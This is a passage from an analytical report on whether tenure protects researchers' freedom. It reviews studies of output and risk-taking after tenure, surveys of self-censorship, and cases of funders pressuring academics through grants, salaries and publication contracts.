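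A "home run" was a paper in the top 10 percent by citations among those published the same year, and a "bomb" was one in the bottom 10 percent. In the two years after tenure, publications and home runs both fell by about 30 percent. Over the next eight years, publications fell by a further 15 percent and home runs by a further 35 percent. A decade after tenure, the economists were therefore publishing about 40 percent fewer papers a year and less than half as many home runs. A paper's chance of being a home run dropped from 20 to 15 percent. Bombs became about 35 percent more common between the second and tenth years after tenure.

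The drop in the first two years is weak evidence about motivation. Universities tend to grant tenure after an unusually good run, which few people could keep up, and candidates try to publish their papers before the decision. Brogaard and colleagues therefore put more weight on the long decline that followed, which they attributed mainly to professors taking fewer risks.

Their figures don't fit that explanation very well. Someone who started taking fewer risks should write fewer bombs as well as fewer home runs, but these economists wrote more bombs. That looks more like the reduced effort in the last row of the table. Brogaard and colleagues suggest something close to this, that tenured professors might promote their papers less at conferences or choose easier topics.

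Brogaard and colleagues considered several other explanations. Age seemed an unlikely cause because people who got tenure in their fifth, sixth or seventh year all peaked around the time of the decision. Tenured professors also have more committee and administrative work. The team argued that busy researchers would drop their least promising projects first, which should have raised the share of home runs, but the share fell. Among the 333 people who had begun their careers at ten elite universities, the declines between the second and tenth years were the same, at 15 and 35 percent. The pattern also held for people with tenure by 1994, whose papers had at least ten years to attract readers.

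A professor who spends four years on an idea that doesn't work may publish nothing about it, and her publication record will then look the same as if she had done no research. Major successes could even become less common as research became bolder, if most of the new projects were long shots. But if tenure is working as its defenders hope, some of those long shots should eventually succeed, and this sample showed no sign of more major successes after ten years.

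### Why the two studies differ

Tripodi and colleagues and Brogaard and colleagues both found that highly cited papers became less common after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues also found that output fell in economics and business. Their findings differ mainly on whether tenured professors try new things.

Brogaard and colleagues also tested this, checking whether each of 16,280 papers had a coauthor the professor had never worked with, or appeared in a journal or subject area new to her. They found no increase in any of these after tenure, after adjusting for calendar year and years as a professor. When they compared each person's papers only with her own earlier ones, all three changes were around one percentage point or less, too small to distinguish from zero.

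But the economists would have missed most of the changes that Tripodi and colleagues counted, because they divided economics and finance into just twelve areas, such as labor economics and international economics, and identified the area by the journal. A labor economist who moved from studying the minimum wage to studying injuries at work would probably have stayed in the same area. Tripodi and colleagues would have counted a new topic as soon as her papers began to cite a different set of sources. If she published the injury research in a medical journal, the economists would not have counted it at all, because that journal was not among their 51, and her most adventurous work would have appeared in their data as a fall in output.

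The study of economists was also small enough that it could easily have missed an increase as slight as the 1.6 percentage points found in the larger sample. Its estimate for new subject areas has a margin of error of about two percentage points in either direction. The two studies measure different outcomes, but their findings of no increase among economists and a small increase across 15 disciplines can both be true.

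The studies also covered different periods. The economists all had tenure before 2004, while the larger group got it between 2012 and 2015. Brogaard and colleagues followed the economists for ten years after tenure instead of five, so any loss of energy had longer to develop. They also adjusted for years in the profession when they looked for new research directions, but the figure of two-thirds taking up a new topic is not adjusted for this.

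Professors seem to do somewhat more unusual work after tenure, especially outside economics, and to be cited less for it. It is less clear whether tenure causes either change, because universities don't assign tenure at random and professors who have it differ from their younger selves in many other ways.

### A funder that tolerates failure

Another way to study security is to compare researchers who have similar university jobs but are funded on different terms. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two groups of American biologists. One group had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research. The other relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that pays for most academic work in the field.

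The standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with experiments mapped out in advance. Reviewers often wanted preliminary results before funding anything, and were unlikely to renew a grant if the project had failed. HHMI appointed scientists for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once, and let them abandon one idea and start another without asking permission. The first review was fairly lenient, and HHMI gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for another source. The team chose HHMI's program because its terms closely match what Manso's theory recommends for encouraging exploration.

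Azoulay and colleagues open with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if it failed. Four years later he had good evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007. Although he took a serious research risk, he didn't risk reprisal, because his success delighted his funder.

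The early version of the study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI first supported between 1993 and 1995 through 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). HHMI appoints people who are already doing very well, so an average NIH scientist would make a poor comparison. Azoulay and colleagues instead chose NIH scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI scientists' and compared how the two groups changed over time.

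HHMI support increased a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39 percent and the number in the top 1 percent by citations by an estimated 96 percent. Flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the HHMI appointment, increased by 35 percent. These estimates use citation counts adjusted for the age of each paper. HHMI scientists also worked on more novel subjects, judging by the keywords attached to their papers, and a wider range of journals cited them.

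Risk-taking should produce both more successes and more failures, and Azoulay and colleagues interpreted the numbers this way. But the evidence from flops is weaker than it looks, because someone who publishes 39 percent more papers would probably have about 39 percent more flops even if her projects were no riskier. Roughly adjusted for the number of papers, top papers became about 40 percent more common, and flops remained about as common as before. That looks more like better research than riskier research. The change in keywords is stronger evidence that the scientists were exploring.

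The main weakness is that HHMI picked scientists it expected to do great things, and Azoulay and colleagues could find nothing close to random in how it chose them. They matched the groups on what was in the records, but HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that wasn't recorded. Azoulay and colleagues reply that HHMI scientists also flopped more often, which they wouldn't expect if HHMI had merely identified rising stars. But rising stars might also flop more often if they published more of everything.

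HHMI scientists may also have benefited from more money, prestige that attracted citations, contact with other leading scientists, and better students. The team tried to assess these explanations but could not fully separate their effects from those of the award's terms.

The study did not test the effect of tenure. Scientists had to have tenure or be on the tenure track to be eligible for HHMI, so the award gave secure funding to people who mostly had, or could expect, secure jobs. The study does suggest that adventurous research depends on the terms of a scientist's grants as well as on job security.

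### Longer grants and secure jobs

The ideal way to separate the effects of a grant's terms from the effects of the kind of person who wins it would be to assign real grants of different lengths at random, but this would be extremely expensive. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) instead asked professors to imagine such grants.

The data came from a national survey of professors at about 150 of the largest American research institutions, conducted from October 2022 to March 2023. Each respondent read about a hypothetical grant that she could spend on any research. The survey randomly varied the grant's amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. She then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow her to make from a list of five: pursuing riskier projects, working faster, moving further from her current work, enlarging existing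 projects, or making her results more accurate.

Of the 4,175 professors in the analysis, 59 percent had tenure. Overall, 53 percent chose riskier projects as one of their two changes. Longer grants made professors more likely to choose riskier projects, but only if they had tenure. Myers and Tham inferred that job security and long grants each make the other more useful. This makes sense, because a ten-year grant will not much help a tenure-track professor whose university decides on her future in the fourth year and expects papers by then.

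The survey randomized the grants but not tenure, so other differences between junior and senior professors could account for the result. Myers and Tham note that tenured professors may be more willing to take risks because they have built up reputations and resources. Myers and Tham also tested for differences between many kinds of researchers and rarely found a significant one. Testing that many differences tends to turn up a few by chance, so it would be good to see the result repeated.

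According to Myers and Tham, realistic changes in a grant's size or length, of about 15 to 30 percent, shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Doubling a grant from three years to six is equivalent to about five successive increases of 15 percent. If each increase adds a point, the share of professors choosing riskier projects would rise by about 5 points, from roughly 53 percent to 58. At the same rate, HHMI's extension of its own awards from five years to seven would add two or three points.

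This conversion is rough because it assumes that equal percentage increases always have equal effects, and it starts from a range that covers several strategies and professors with and without tenure. The effect on risk-taking among tenured professors alone could be larger, but even an effect twice as large would not change most professors' choices.

Professors also cared much more about money than time. In a second experiment, Myers and Tham looked for pairs of grants that a respondent would find equally attractive. They modeled the value of a grant of amount A and duration D as

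$$v = \alpha A^{\gamma} D^{1-\gamma}$$

where α varies from person to person and γ measures the importance of money relative to time. Their estimate of γ was about 0.8, so a 1 percent increase in money was worth about four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time. The formula implies that a typical professor would give up only about 16 percent of a grant to have twice as long to spend it. Many professors expect to win other grants, so the end of any one of them may not worry them much.

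Professors also predicted that larger grants would make them more likely to expand their existing projects and less likely to pursue new directions. A funder who wants surprising research might therefore do better to spread the money among more people, though these predictions are weak evidence for doing so.

The survey is limited evidence, partly because only 3.3 percent of the people who received the invitation completed it. Myers and Tham used randomly assigned rewards and reminders to correct for this, and found that respondents resembled other professors in their grants and publications, but people who answer surveys about research may still be unusual. The money in the survey was also imaginary, so respondents could promise a riskier project without having to carry it out.

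### Novel is not the same as unwelcome

Myers and Tham used "riskier projects" in their survey to mean projects with a wider spread of possible outcomes. A few professors may have thought of the company that funds their laboratory when they answered, but Myers and Tham didn't ask about that. The other three teams studied published papers, and none recorded whether a new topic was unwelcome to a funder.

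Brogaard and colleagues' measures of novelty and citations don't show whether researchers become more willing to criticize their funders after tenure. Suppose a toxicologist has spent ten years studying a solvent made by her sponsor. After tenure, she switches to frog migration and starts citing ecology and geography journals alongside her usual toxicology journals. Her papers may well count as novel, though they pose no threat to her sponsor. Suppose a colleague instead uses her tenure to publish a count of workplace injuries at her own sponsor, citing the usual journals. If she had already studied workplace safety, her paper is unlikely to count as novel because it continues an old topic. It might also attract few citations, since the result is of more interest to a regulator than to other scientists, so it could even be what Brogaard and colleagues call a bomb.

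Researchers studying reprisal risk would have to find out who paid for each professor's work and whether each result helped or harmed that funder, then compare the same professors before and after tenure. They would still miss questions that professors had avoided out of fear, because those questions would not appear in published papers.

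## Whether tenured researchers speak more freely

In surveys, researchers sometimes admit what they have been afraid to ask or say. Three surveys compare academics by tenure or rank, and a fourth compares Australian scientists at universities with those in government and industry. None followed the same people before and after tenure, and only one covered people whose funding was under threat.

### Predictions about colleagues

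*Is tenure justified?* (2007), by Stephen Ceci, Wendy Williams and Katrin Mueller-Johnson, reports the largest survey, of 1,004 randomly selected faculty members at top-ranked institutions. The researchers described dilemmas about teaching, research and wrongdoing, and asked participants to predict how colleagues would typically respond.

Respondents expected full professors to be the most willing to teach an unpopular course, study a controversial topic or report misconduct. They expected associate professors, the rank below, to be more cautious, even those with tenure. Ceci and colleagues concluded that promotion to full professor predicts outspokenness better than tenure does, and that academic freedom is therefore a poor justification for tenure. Answers differed little by gender, type of institution or whether the respondent was a behavioral scientist.

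Respondents also thought that other people were more likely to exercise academic freedom than they were themselves. They can't all be right, so they either overestimated their colleagues' courage or underestimated their own. That makes the survey a poor guide to how outspoken professors are. The comparison between ranks could still hold if respondents exaggerated equally for every rank, but they may simply have relied on a stereotype of full professors as older, confident people who say what they like.

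*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the study with commentaries, many of them critical. Greenberg and Billings (2006), in *In defense of the tenure system*, accepted the findings but objected that surveys do not always reflect real life. They had used tenure to defend academics, and few of those cases resembled the dilemmas in the survey. The objection is serious because someone whom a dean has never threatened may not know how she would react, and the survey had her guess about a colleague.

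Jacobson (2007) argued that the results allow another interpretation, which undercuts the conclusion, and that the team should also have looked at institutions that don't grant tenure. Full professors at the universities surveyed almost always have both tenure and seniority, and their boldness may depend on having both. If a university abolished tenure, its full professors might become as careful as everyone else. Jacobson also thought that the questions about whistle-blowing, which made up much of the survey, were less relevant to the case for tenure than the team supposed. Reporting a colleague for fraud is unpleasant under any contract, and it differs from publishing an unwelcome result.

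Associate professors may be cautious because they still want things that tenure doesn't guarantee. Ruscio and Kelly-Woessner (2007), in *Tenure as a necessary but not sufficient requirement for academic freedom*, pointed to the other career goals professors weigh, including moving to another university. An associate professor may still hope for a promotion or a better job elsewhere, and her senior colleagues have a say in both. If this explanation is right, associate professors who have given up on promotion and don't want to move should be about as outspoken as full professors, but nobody in this exchange tested that.

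The harshest of these commentaries, *Scientific psychology and tenure* (2006), objects to the statistical analysis and calls it "at best premature" to draw a conclusion against tenure from one study. It also criticizes Ceci and colleagues for not translating their scale into terms useful for policy. A university can't tell from a gap between two ranks on a rating scale how many more of its professors would speak up.

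In their reply, *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson agreed that tenure has many important benefits and that the question needed more research. They still maintained that tenure, as top-ranked institutions practice it, does little for academic freedom. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that academics don't expect tenure alone to make a colleague outspoken. To show that tenure does little, they would have needed to compare tenured professors with similar professors who don't have it.

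### What psychologists admit to

In late 2021, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 psychology faculty at 133 highly ranked American universities to take an anonymous survey about themselves for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024). About a tenth (470) answered at least some of the survey.

The survey used ten statements, drawn from 41 interviews, that psychologists might hesitate to discuss. Most concerned race, sex or gender, including one on whether bias is the main reason for the shortage of women in science. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs if the subject came up in a professional setting, such as a conference. They also rated their risk of various consequences, including dismissal, if they shared their views openly.

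Clark and colleagues inferred tenure from rank. Of the people who gave their position, they counted the 312 associate, full and emeritus professors as tenured and the other 107 as untenured. The two groups gave very similar answers.

| Average score (0–100) | Tenured | Untenured | Difference | Range of true differences that fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | 40.01 | 40.55 | 0.54 | −5 to 6 |
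| Fear of dismissal | 16.83 | 20.37 | 3.54 | −2 to 9 |

The last column follows from the sizes of the two groups and how much individual answers varied. For self-censorship, answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is

$$26 \sqrt{\frac{1}{312} + \frac{1}{107}} \approx 2.9$$

The range extends about twice that far on either side of the observed difference. It would contain the true difference in about 95 percent of such surveys, if the people who answered were typical.

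By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, a large difference is 0.8 standard deviations, or about 21 points here, and a medium one is about 13 points. The survey results make both very unlikely, but they are compatible with a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5 points. If tenure reduced self-censorship by 5 points, a survey of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about six times out of ten.

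The result for fear of being fired is even less conclusive. Tenured professors were about 17 percent less afraid than untenured ones, and the data are consistent with anything from 44 percent less afraid to 9 percent more. Clark and colleagues are right that the difference is not statistically significant, but they claim in their abstract that tenured professors reported as much fear of being fired as untenured ones, which these data don't establish.

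Inferring tenure from rank may also have made the difference look smaller, because promotion and tenure don't always come together. If one person in ten in each group belonged in the other, a true difference of 4.4 points in fear of dismissal would appear as 3.5. The untenured group probably mixed people on the tenure track, who have a prospect of tenure to protect, with people in posts that never lead to it. The emeritus professors are retired and have no job to lose, which should have made the tenured group look less afraid.

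The tenured group probably also had a larger share of men, since men in the survey were older than women on average. Men were more reluctant than women to share their views on nine of the ten topics, so this imbalance could hide some benefit of tenure, but not much. Averaged over the ten topics, men scored roughly 9 points higher on reluctance. If the share of men were 15 percentage points higher in the tenured group than in the untenured group, that would raise the tenured group's average by only a little over 1 point.

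Clark and colleagues found that their respondents closely matched the wider population of psychology professors in academic position, age, gender and politics. That is reassuring, but the most frightened people may still have ignored the invitation. If frightened people without tenure were especially likely to do so, the survey would underestimate the difference tenure makes.

### Scientists whose grants Congress attacked

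In 2003, a group of health researchers had reason to fear the government that funded their work, whereas the psychologists mostly had to fear colleagues, students and strangers on the internet. That July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed canceling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior. The House rejected this by two votes. In October, members of Congress asked the NIH director to explain the medical benefit of ten grants. A congressional aide then sent the NIH the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed to have written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it, and nobody lost any funding.

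For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers whose grants had come under attack. In 2006 she sent a survey to all 162, and 82 completed it. About half of them (51 percent) had started removing words such as "gay," "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk,'" one explained. About a quarter (24 percent) had changed the research itself. Most of these had dropped a study or decided not to renew it, and the rest had reframed one to make it less sensitive. One researcher switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples.

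About 10 percent reacted the opposite way, saying the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicize the research. Kempner found no differences in tenure, seniority, gender or discipline between this group and those who censored themselves, but she suggests that her sample may have been too small to reveal any.

The sample was too small to reveal modest differences between researchers with and without tenure, since only eight of the 82, or 10 percent, were emboldened. Full professors dominated the list of targets, so suppose that 60 of the 82 had tenure and 22 did not. If seven of the emboldened researchers had tenure and one did not, the rates would be 12 percent and 5 percent. One more emboldened researcher without tenure would close most of that gap. Removing words was much more common, but even there the rates for tenured and untenured researchers would have had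 to differ by about 24 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The emboldened researchers also admitted to censoring themselves in some ways, so the emboldened and self-censoring groups overlapped.

These researchers were afraid of losing grants, which tenure doesn't protect. Kempner's interviewees said that only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted, so a tenured professor who needed one had much the same reason to delete a word as an untenured colleague. Even a much larger survey with the same result would therefore not show that tenure had failed.

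Four of the 82 made bigger changes to their careers because of the controversy. One moved abroad and another left academic research. The other two left posts in which they had to raise their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay. Two people are not much evidence, but their moves suggest that fear of a funder can lead researchers to seek more secure pay.

Kempner asked about specific actions, which makes her survey more informative than a rating of how reluctant people feel. But the researchers had mixed motives for those actions. NIH project officers often advised applicants to remove the words, so some of this self-censorship was cooperation with a friendly agency to get past hostile legislators. Most of the researchers considered the changes cosmetic, and the studies went ahead. The quarter who dropped or altered studies are better evidence that fear affected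 science, but their research was controversial because of its subject, and none of them had been planning to criticize the NIH or Congress.

### Why tenure might seem to make no difference

Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure has little effect on self-censorship because it doesn't protect professors against the consequences they fear most. Their figures support this. Across all respondents, fear of attacks on social media averaged 64 out of 100, ostracism by peers 55 and stigma 53. Tenure mostly protects against being fired, and fear of that averaged 18, the lowest of the nine consequences in the survey.

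One of those nine consequences was a career-damaging bias in "publishing, promotion, awards, grants, talk invites." It scored 45, about two and a half times the score for being fired, and tenured professors were no less worried about it. This was the closest the survey came to asking about funders, but the responses don't separate worry about grantmakers from worry about journal editors or conference organizers.

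Fear of peers can explain why tenured and untenured professors censored themselves equally, but not why tenured professors were almost as afraid of being fired. Clark and colleagues suggest that this could be a floor effect, meaning that scores were already so low that they had little room to fall. About 40 percent of the respondents had no fear of dismissal at all, so tenure could not have made them less afraid. But the untenured professors averaged 20, and if tenure had removed the fear completely, the survey would easily have detected the 20-point drop. A floor effect can explain why the gap wasn't enormous, but it leaves open why tenured professors still averaged 17. Some may doubt that their university would honor tenure under pressure. Others may have moved the slider to 5 or 10 to mean "hardly any."

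Selection could produce the same pattern even if tenure makes people more outspoken. Departments may turn down outspoken candidates, as some critics of the tenure track suspect. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people start on the tenure track and 30 of them are outspoken. Departments grant tenure to 15 of those 30, but to 56 of the 70 cautious ones. If tenure changed nobody's behavior, 15 of the 71 tenured professors, or 21 percent, would be outspoken. Now suppose that tenure makes six of the 56 cautious professors, about one in nine, outspoken. The outspoken share rises to 21 of 71, or about 30 percent, roughly the same as among the people who started. A survey would find almost no difference between people with and without tenure, despite tenure's effect.

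Selection could also favor outspoken researchers, if departments like candidates who attract attention. To find out, a study would have to survey the same people before and after the tenure decision, including those who were turned down.

The measures may also be too blunt. People with popular views have little to fear with or without tenure, so its protection can show up only among people with unpopular views. In the psychology survey, professors who believed the statements were true were more reluctant to share their view than those who doubted them on nine of the ten topics. The exception was whether academia discriminates against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant. The comparison by tenure averages people with unpopular views together with everyone else. If a third of professors held an unpopular view and tenure reduced their reluctance by 12 points, the overall average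 would fall by only 4. The survey could easily have missed a drop that small, even though the benefit to those professors would be real.

Of these explanations, fear of peers has the most support, because the professors' own ratings point to it. Blunt measures probably also contributed. Selection is plausible but untested, and the floor effect explains the least. But fear of peers is also the least likely to apply to a researcher who criticizes her funder. Her colleagues might admire her for publishing a count of injuries at a sponsor's factory, leaving the sponsor and the university as her main worries. Tenure would then matter more to her than it did to the psychologists, as long as the sponsor could hurt her most through her job.

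### Ecologists in universities, government and industry

Differences between employers are much larger than differences between ranks. *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences* (Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 220 Australian ecologists and conservation specialists, conducted in 2018 and 2019. The survey asked whether employers had unduly modified respondents' work, defined as making substantive changes that played down, hid or misled people about environmental damage, and whether respondents had been forbidden to communicate publicly about their research.

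| Percentage of respondents | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer unduly modified their work | 5 | 34 | 30 |
| Had been forbidden to communicate publicly about their research | 9 | 52 | 38 |
| Thought the limits on public comment were excessive | 16 | 61 | 34 |

We can't infer from these percentages how common suppression is among Australian ecologists, because the Ecological Society of Australia advertised the survey to its members and followers, and people with a grievance had more reason than most to respond. The comparison between sectors is more reliable, but only if aggrieved people were equally keen to respond in all three. The groups were fairly small, with 88 people from universities, 79 from government and 47 from industry, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 5 percent and 34 percent.

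Driscoll and colleagues compared workplaces and did not separate permanent staff from people on fixed-term posts within each sector, so their results don't show whether job security explains the difference. Australian universities also generally offer "continuing" posts instead of American-style tenure. These have no end date, but a university can make the holder redundant, so a permanent public servant may have a job that is just as secure.

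The three groups also did different work. All the university respondents had research roles, but 27 percent of those in government worked in policy or management. More than half of the industry group were environmental consultants, whose clients may be the developers or mining companies that need a project approved. About a third of the industry group worked for nongovernmental organizations, which have different interests from consultants.

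The most important difference may be who has the right to approve a text. A government agency often publishes reports in its own name, so managers read them first and can change them, whereas a university rarely edits a professor's paper before she submits it. The share of people whose employers modified their work therefore depends partly on how often employers get the chance. Some government scientists didn't object to this control. Of the 62 who commented on their employers' written policies, half considered them reasonable, many because they thought an agency needed to give a consistent message.

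Government employees can also be dismissed for speech that a university might have to tolerate. Driscoll and colleagues cite a case in which Australia's High Court upheld the dismissal of a public servant for anonymously posting scathing criticism of government policy outside working hours. The government could fire her because the posts broke its code of conduct. An employee who is otherwise very hard to dismiss may still have no protection as a critic if criticism is a permitted reason for dismissal.

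People in the three sectors gave different reasons for keeping quiet in public. In government, 82 percent blamed senior management, 72 percent workplace policy and 63 percent the minister's office. University researchers were less constrained by their managers, but 53 percent held back because they feared for their funding, a larger share than in either of the other sectors. One respondent wanted to write an article about the effects of mining for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. The university disliked the idea because it received money from a mining company.

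University researchers also had reasons for staying silent that job security could not remove. About three-quarters worried that the media would misrepresent them, and almost as many feared being drawn into subjects beyond their expertise. The second worry may also have affected the psychology survey, which asked every respondent about the same ten topics. A specialist in eyesight might be reluctant to discuss the causes of crime at a conference simply because she doesn't know much about them.

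Thirty-four percent of the ecologists had responded to suppression at work by secretly passing information to colleagues who were freer to use it, and the share was similar in all three sectors. This supports the argument that a field benefits from having a few secure members. A survey that compares how freely secure and insecure researchers speak would miss this benefit, because insecure researchers who pass on information would still be counted as silent. The benefit also depends on what the recipients do with the information, and Driscoll and colleagues did not measure how much of it reached the public.

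## How funders can still put pressure on a tenured researcher

A tenured researcher who agrees to publish a colleague's worrying result takes risks. Her university can't easily dismiss her, but a funder may be able to cancel her grant, enforce a contract she signed, attack her reputation or put pressure on the university. If the funder is the state, it can also change what tenure guarantees.

### Grants, laboratories and salaries

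Grants pay most of the costs of a university laboratory, including students, technicians, animals and chemicals. A tenured professor who loses her grants still has the right to do research, but she may have no students or staff to help her.

Tenure normally protects at least a researcher's own salary, but at American medical schools it often doesn't. In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed all 126 accredited schools, and all replied. AAMC's *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (2010) reports that 119 of them offered tenure to basic scientists, who mostly do research and don't treat patients. At 45 of those schools (38 percent), tenure carried no financial guarantee. Another 59 guaranteed a specific part of pay, usually a base salary, and only seven guaranteed everything the school paid. Guarantees had become rarer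 over the previous decade, both for basic scientists and for faculty who treat patients.

| Percentage of schools where tenure carried no financial guarantee | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science faculty | 24 | 31 | 35 | 38 |
| Clinical faculty | 29 | 36 | 38 | 41 |

Drexel University's medical college, for example, gave some professors "tenure of title", an honorary designation with no right to any pay. Medical schools had little steady income from which to guarantee salaries. State and local support, tuition and endowments supplied only about 15 percent of their revenue, and most of the rest came from grants and patients.

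These percentages are old, but the trend seems to have continued. AAMC's *Tenure is declining in U.S. medical schools* reports that many schools have limited or ended the guarantee over the past 20 years, though it gives no newer percentage. Tenure itself has also become less common. AAUP's *Tenure and Contingency in US Medical Schools, Fall 2023* reports that about 14 percent of medical faculty have full-time tenured posts, down from 23 percent in 2002. But in 2022, 64 percent of full-time faculty with PhDs in basic science departments had tenure or were on the tenure track. These faculty depend on grants more than clinicians do, so lacking the guarantee hurts them most. If the laboratory scientist in the earlier worked example also had her pay halved for four years after losing a grant, she would face a larger expected loss with tenure than she had faced without it.

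Tufts University's medical school introduced a system like this for professors who already had tenure. Under rules from 2017 to 2019, tenured scientists had three years to start raising at least half of their base salary from outside sources, as CommonWealth Beacon reported. The school cut the pay of those who fell short by roughly $4,500 to $95,500. It also made some of them part-time and reduced or closed their laboratories. Eight professors who had each been at Tufts for at least 20 years sued. According to The EDU Ledger, they argued that the rules curtailed their academic freedom by hurting people whose subjects attract less federal money.

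The Tufts dispute was about money rather than an unwelcome finding, but a rule like this gives grantmakers power over tenured professors' salaries. If a foundation drops a professor because it dislikes her results, her university will cut her pay automatically, even if everyone there admires the results.

In 2024 the highest court in Massachusetts found the promise of "economic security" in the professors' contracts ambiguous and sent the dispute over pay back to a lower court, according to Justia's *Wortis v. Trustees of Tufts College*. The court also ruled that neither economic security nor academic freedom entitled them to any particular laboratory space. TaxProf Blog's *This round to the profs, BUT* (2026), citing the Boston Globe, reported that the professors had since won their case over the changed terms of employment. The victory may not help people elsewhere, because the court treated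 tenure as a contract that depends on its own terms, and a university that never promised economic security could argue that it owes none.

The ruling on laboratory space could matter more to a critic than the ruling on pay, since an experimental scientist needs a laboratory to produce more findings. Sanjiv Kaul, a cardiologist at Oregon Health & Science University, claims that his employer used both kinds of pressure on him. He sued in 2024 over a pay cut. *Cardiologist seeks $2.1M from university after alleging retaliatory pay cuts* (Becker's ASC) reports that he then accused the university of retaliating by redirecting donations that had long supported his research, shrinking his laboratory and proposing to cut his pay by nearly $98,000 more. His supervisor testified to having the authority to redirect the money. In July 2026 a judge found that Kaul was likely to win on retaliation and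 blocked the changes until a trial in February 2027. His protection so far has come from the law on retaliation rather than from tenure, and the alleged retaliation was for his lawsuit rather than for anything he published.

### The federal grant terminations

In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded changes to Harvard University's governance, hiring and admissions. Harvard refused, and the administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding and then began terminating the grants. The affected projects had little to do with the dispute. AAUP, which sued alongside the university, says they included research on detecting breast cancer, overcoming antibiotic resistance and treating long-term radiation exposure.

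Harvard's tenured professors kept their jobs, but many lost the money for their research. Most of them had not criticized the government, and keeping quiet would not have saved their grants, because the government was punishing their employer. By contrast, the scientists Kempner studied knew that their own research was the target, and they kept their grants.

In September 2025, federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard and the AAUP. Reporter.gr's *Δικαστική νίκη του Χάρβαντ έναντι του Τραμπ*, a Greek news article, reports that she found the grant cancellations to be retaliation and unconstitutional coercion. She reversed them and barred the government from ending further grants on similar grounds. She also wrote that faculty and graduate students were "at least as connected to the grants" as Harvard was. That helps researchers because a university normally holds federal grants on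 its professors' behalf, and a professor might otherwise have to rely on the university to challenge a cancellation. The government appealed.

Researchers elsewhere were less successful in court. The NIH had also terminated grants across the country because of their subjects, which included gender identity and health differences between racial groups. In August 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let those terminations stand for the time being. The majority thought researchers probably had to take claims about terminated grants to a specialized court that mainly awards money. Compensation years later is a poor substitute for a grant if patients have left the trial and staff have found other jobs.

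The damage at Harvard also outlasted the court victory. In November 2025 its Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced that it would halve doctoral admissions in science because of uncertainty about federal money. Harvard Magazine's *Union Walkouts, AI Debates, Morgue Case Closed* reports that in September 2026 the dean asked for doctoral admissions to return to 80 percent of their historical level. Donors gave $100 million to support 50 doctoral students, or $2 million in endowment for each, and few universities could replace federal money at that price.

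Job security may still have reduced the fear. AAUP's *New Report Reveals Stark Concerns About Academic Freedom at Yale* describes a survey of 177 Yale professors. One in five had dropped scholarship on potentially controversial topics since January 2025, and the share was higher among those without tenure. A local AAUP chapter ran the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to answer it, so the overall rate may be too high. The survey also asked about fear of deportation and of punishment by the university, so loss of grants was only one possible reason for caution.

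### Contracts and the right to publish

A funder that can veto publication can suppress a researcher's findings without threatening her job. In 1987 Flint Laboratories commissioned Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist on the faculty of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three rival versions. Boots, a British drug company, soon took over the business and the study. Synthroid dominated the market and cost more than its rivals, and the company hoped to show that it was better. By the end of 1990, Dong had tested all four products in 22 women and found them equivalent.

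Boots complained to the university that the study was badly flawed, but the university investigated and found only minor problems. The medical journal JAMA accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it in January 1995, but she withdrew it less than two weeks beforehand. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, Boots had threatened legal action, and the university's lawyers had told her that she would have to defend herself. Boots said it was keeping bad data from misleading doctors. A company scientist then published his own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1996, the drug's new owner stopped blocking publication, and JAMA printed the paper in April 1997.

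Accounts of the case seldom mention whether Dong had tenure, but it would probably have made little difference, because Boots threatened her with a lawsuit and she kept her job throughout. The university could have protected her by refusing the clause or by promising to pay for her defense.

A sponsor can also silence a researcher by withdrawing what she needs to finish the study. For example, if a professor analyzes a company's sales records on the company's computers, the company can close her account, and tenure gives her no right to see the records.

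#### How often funders interfere

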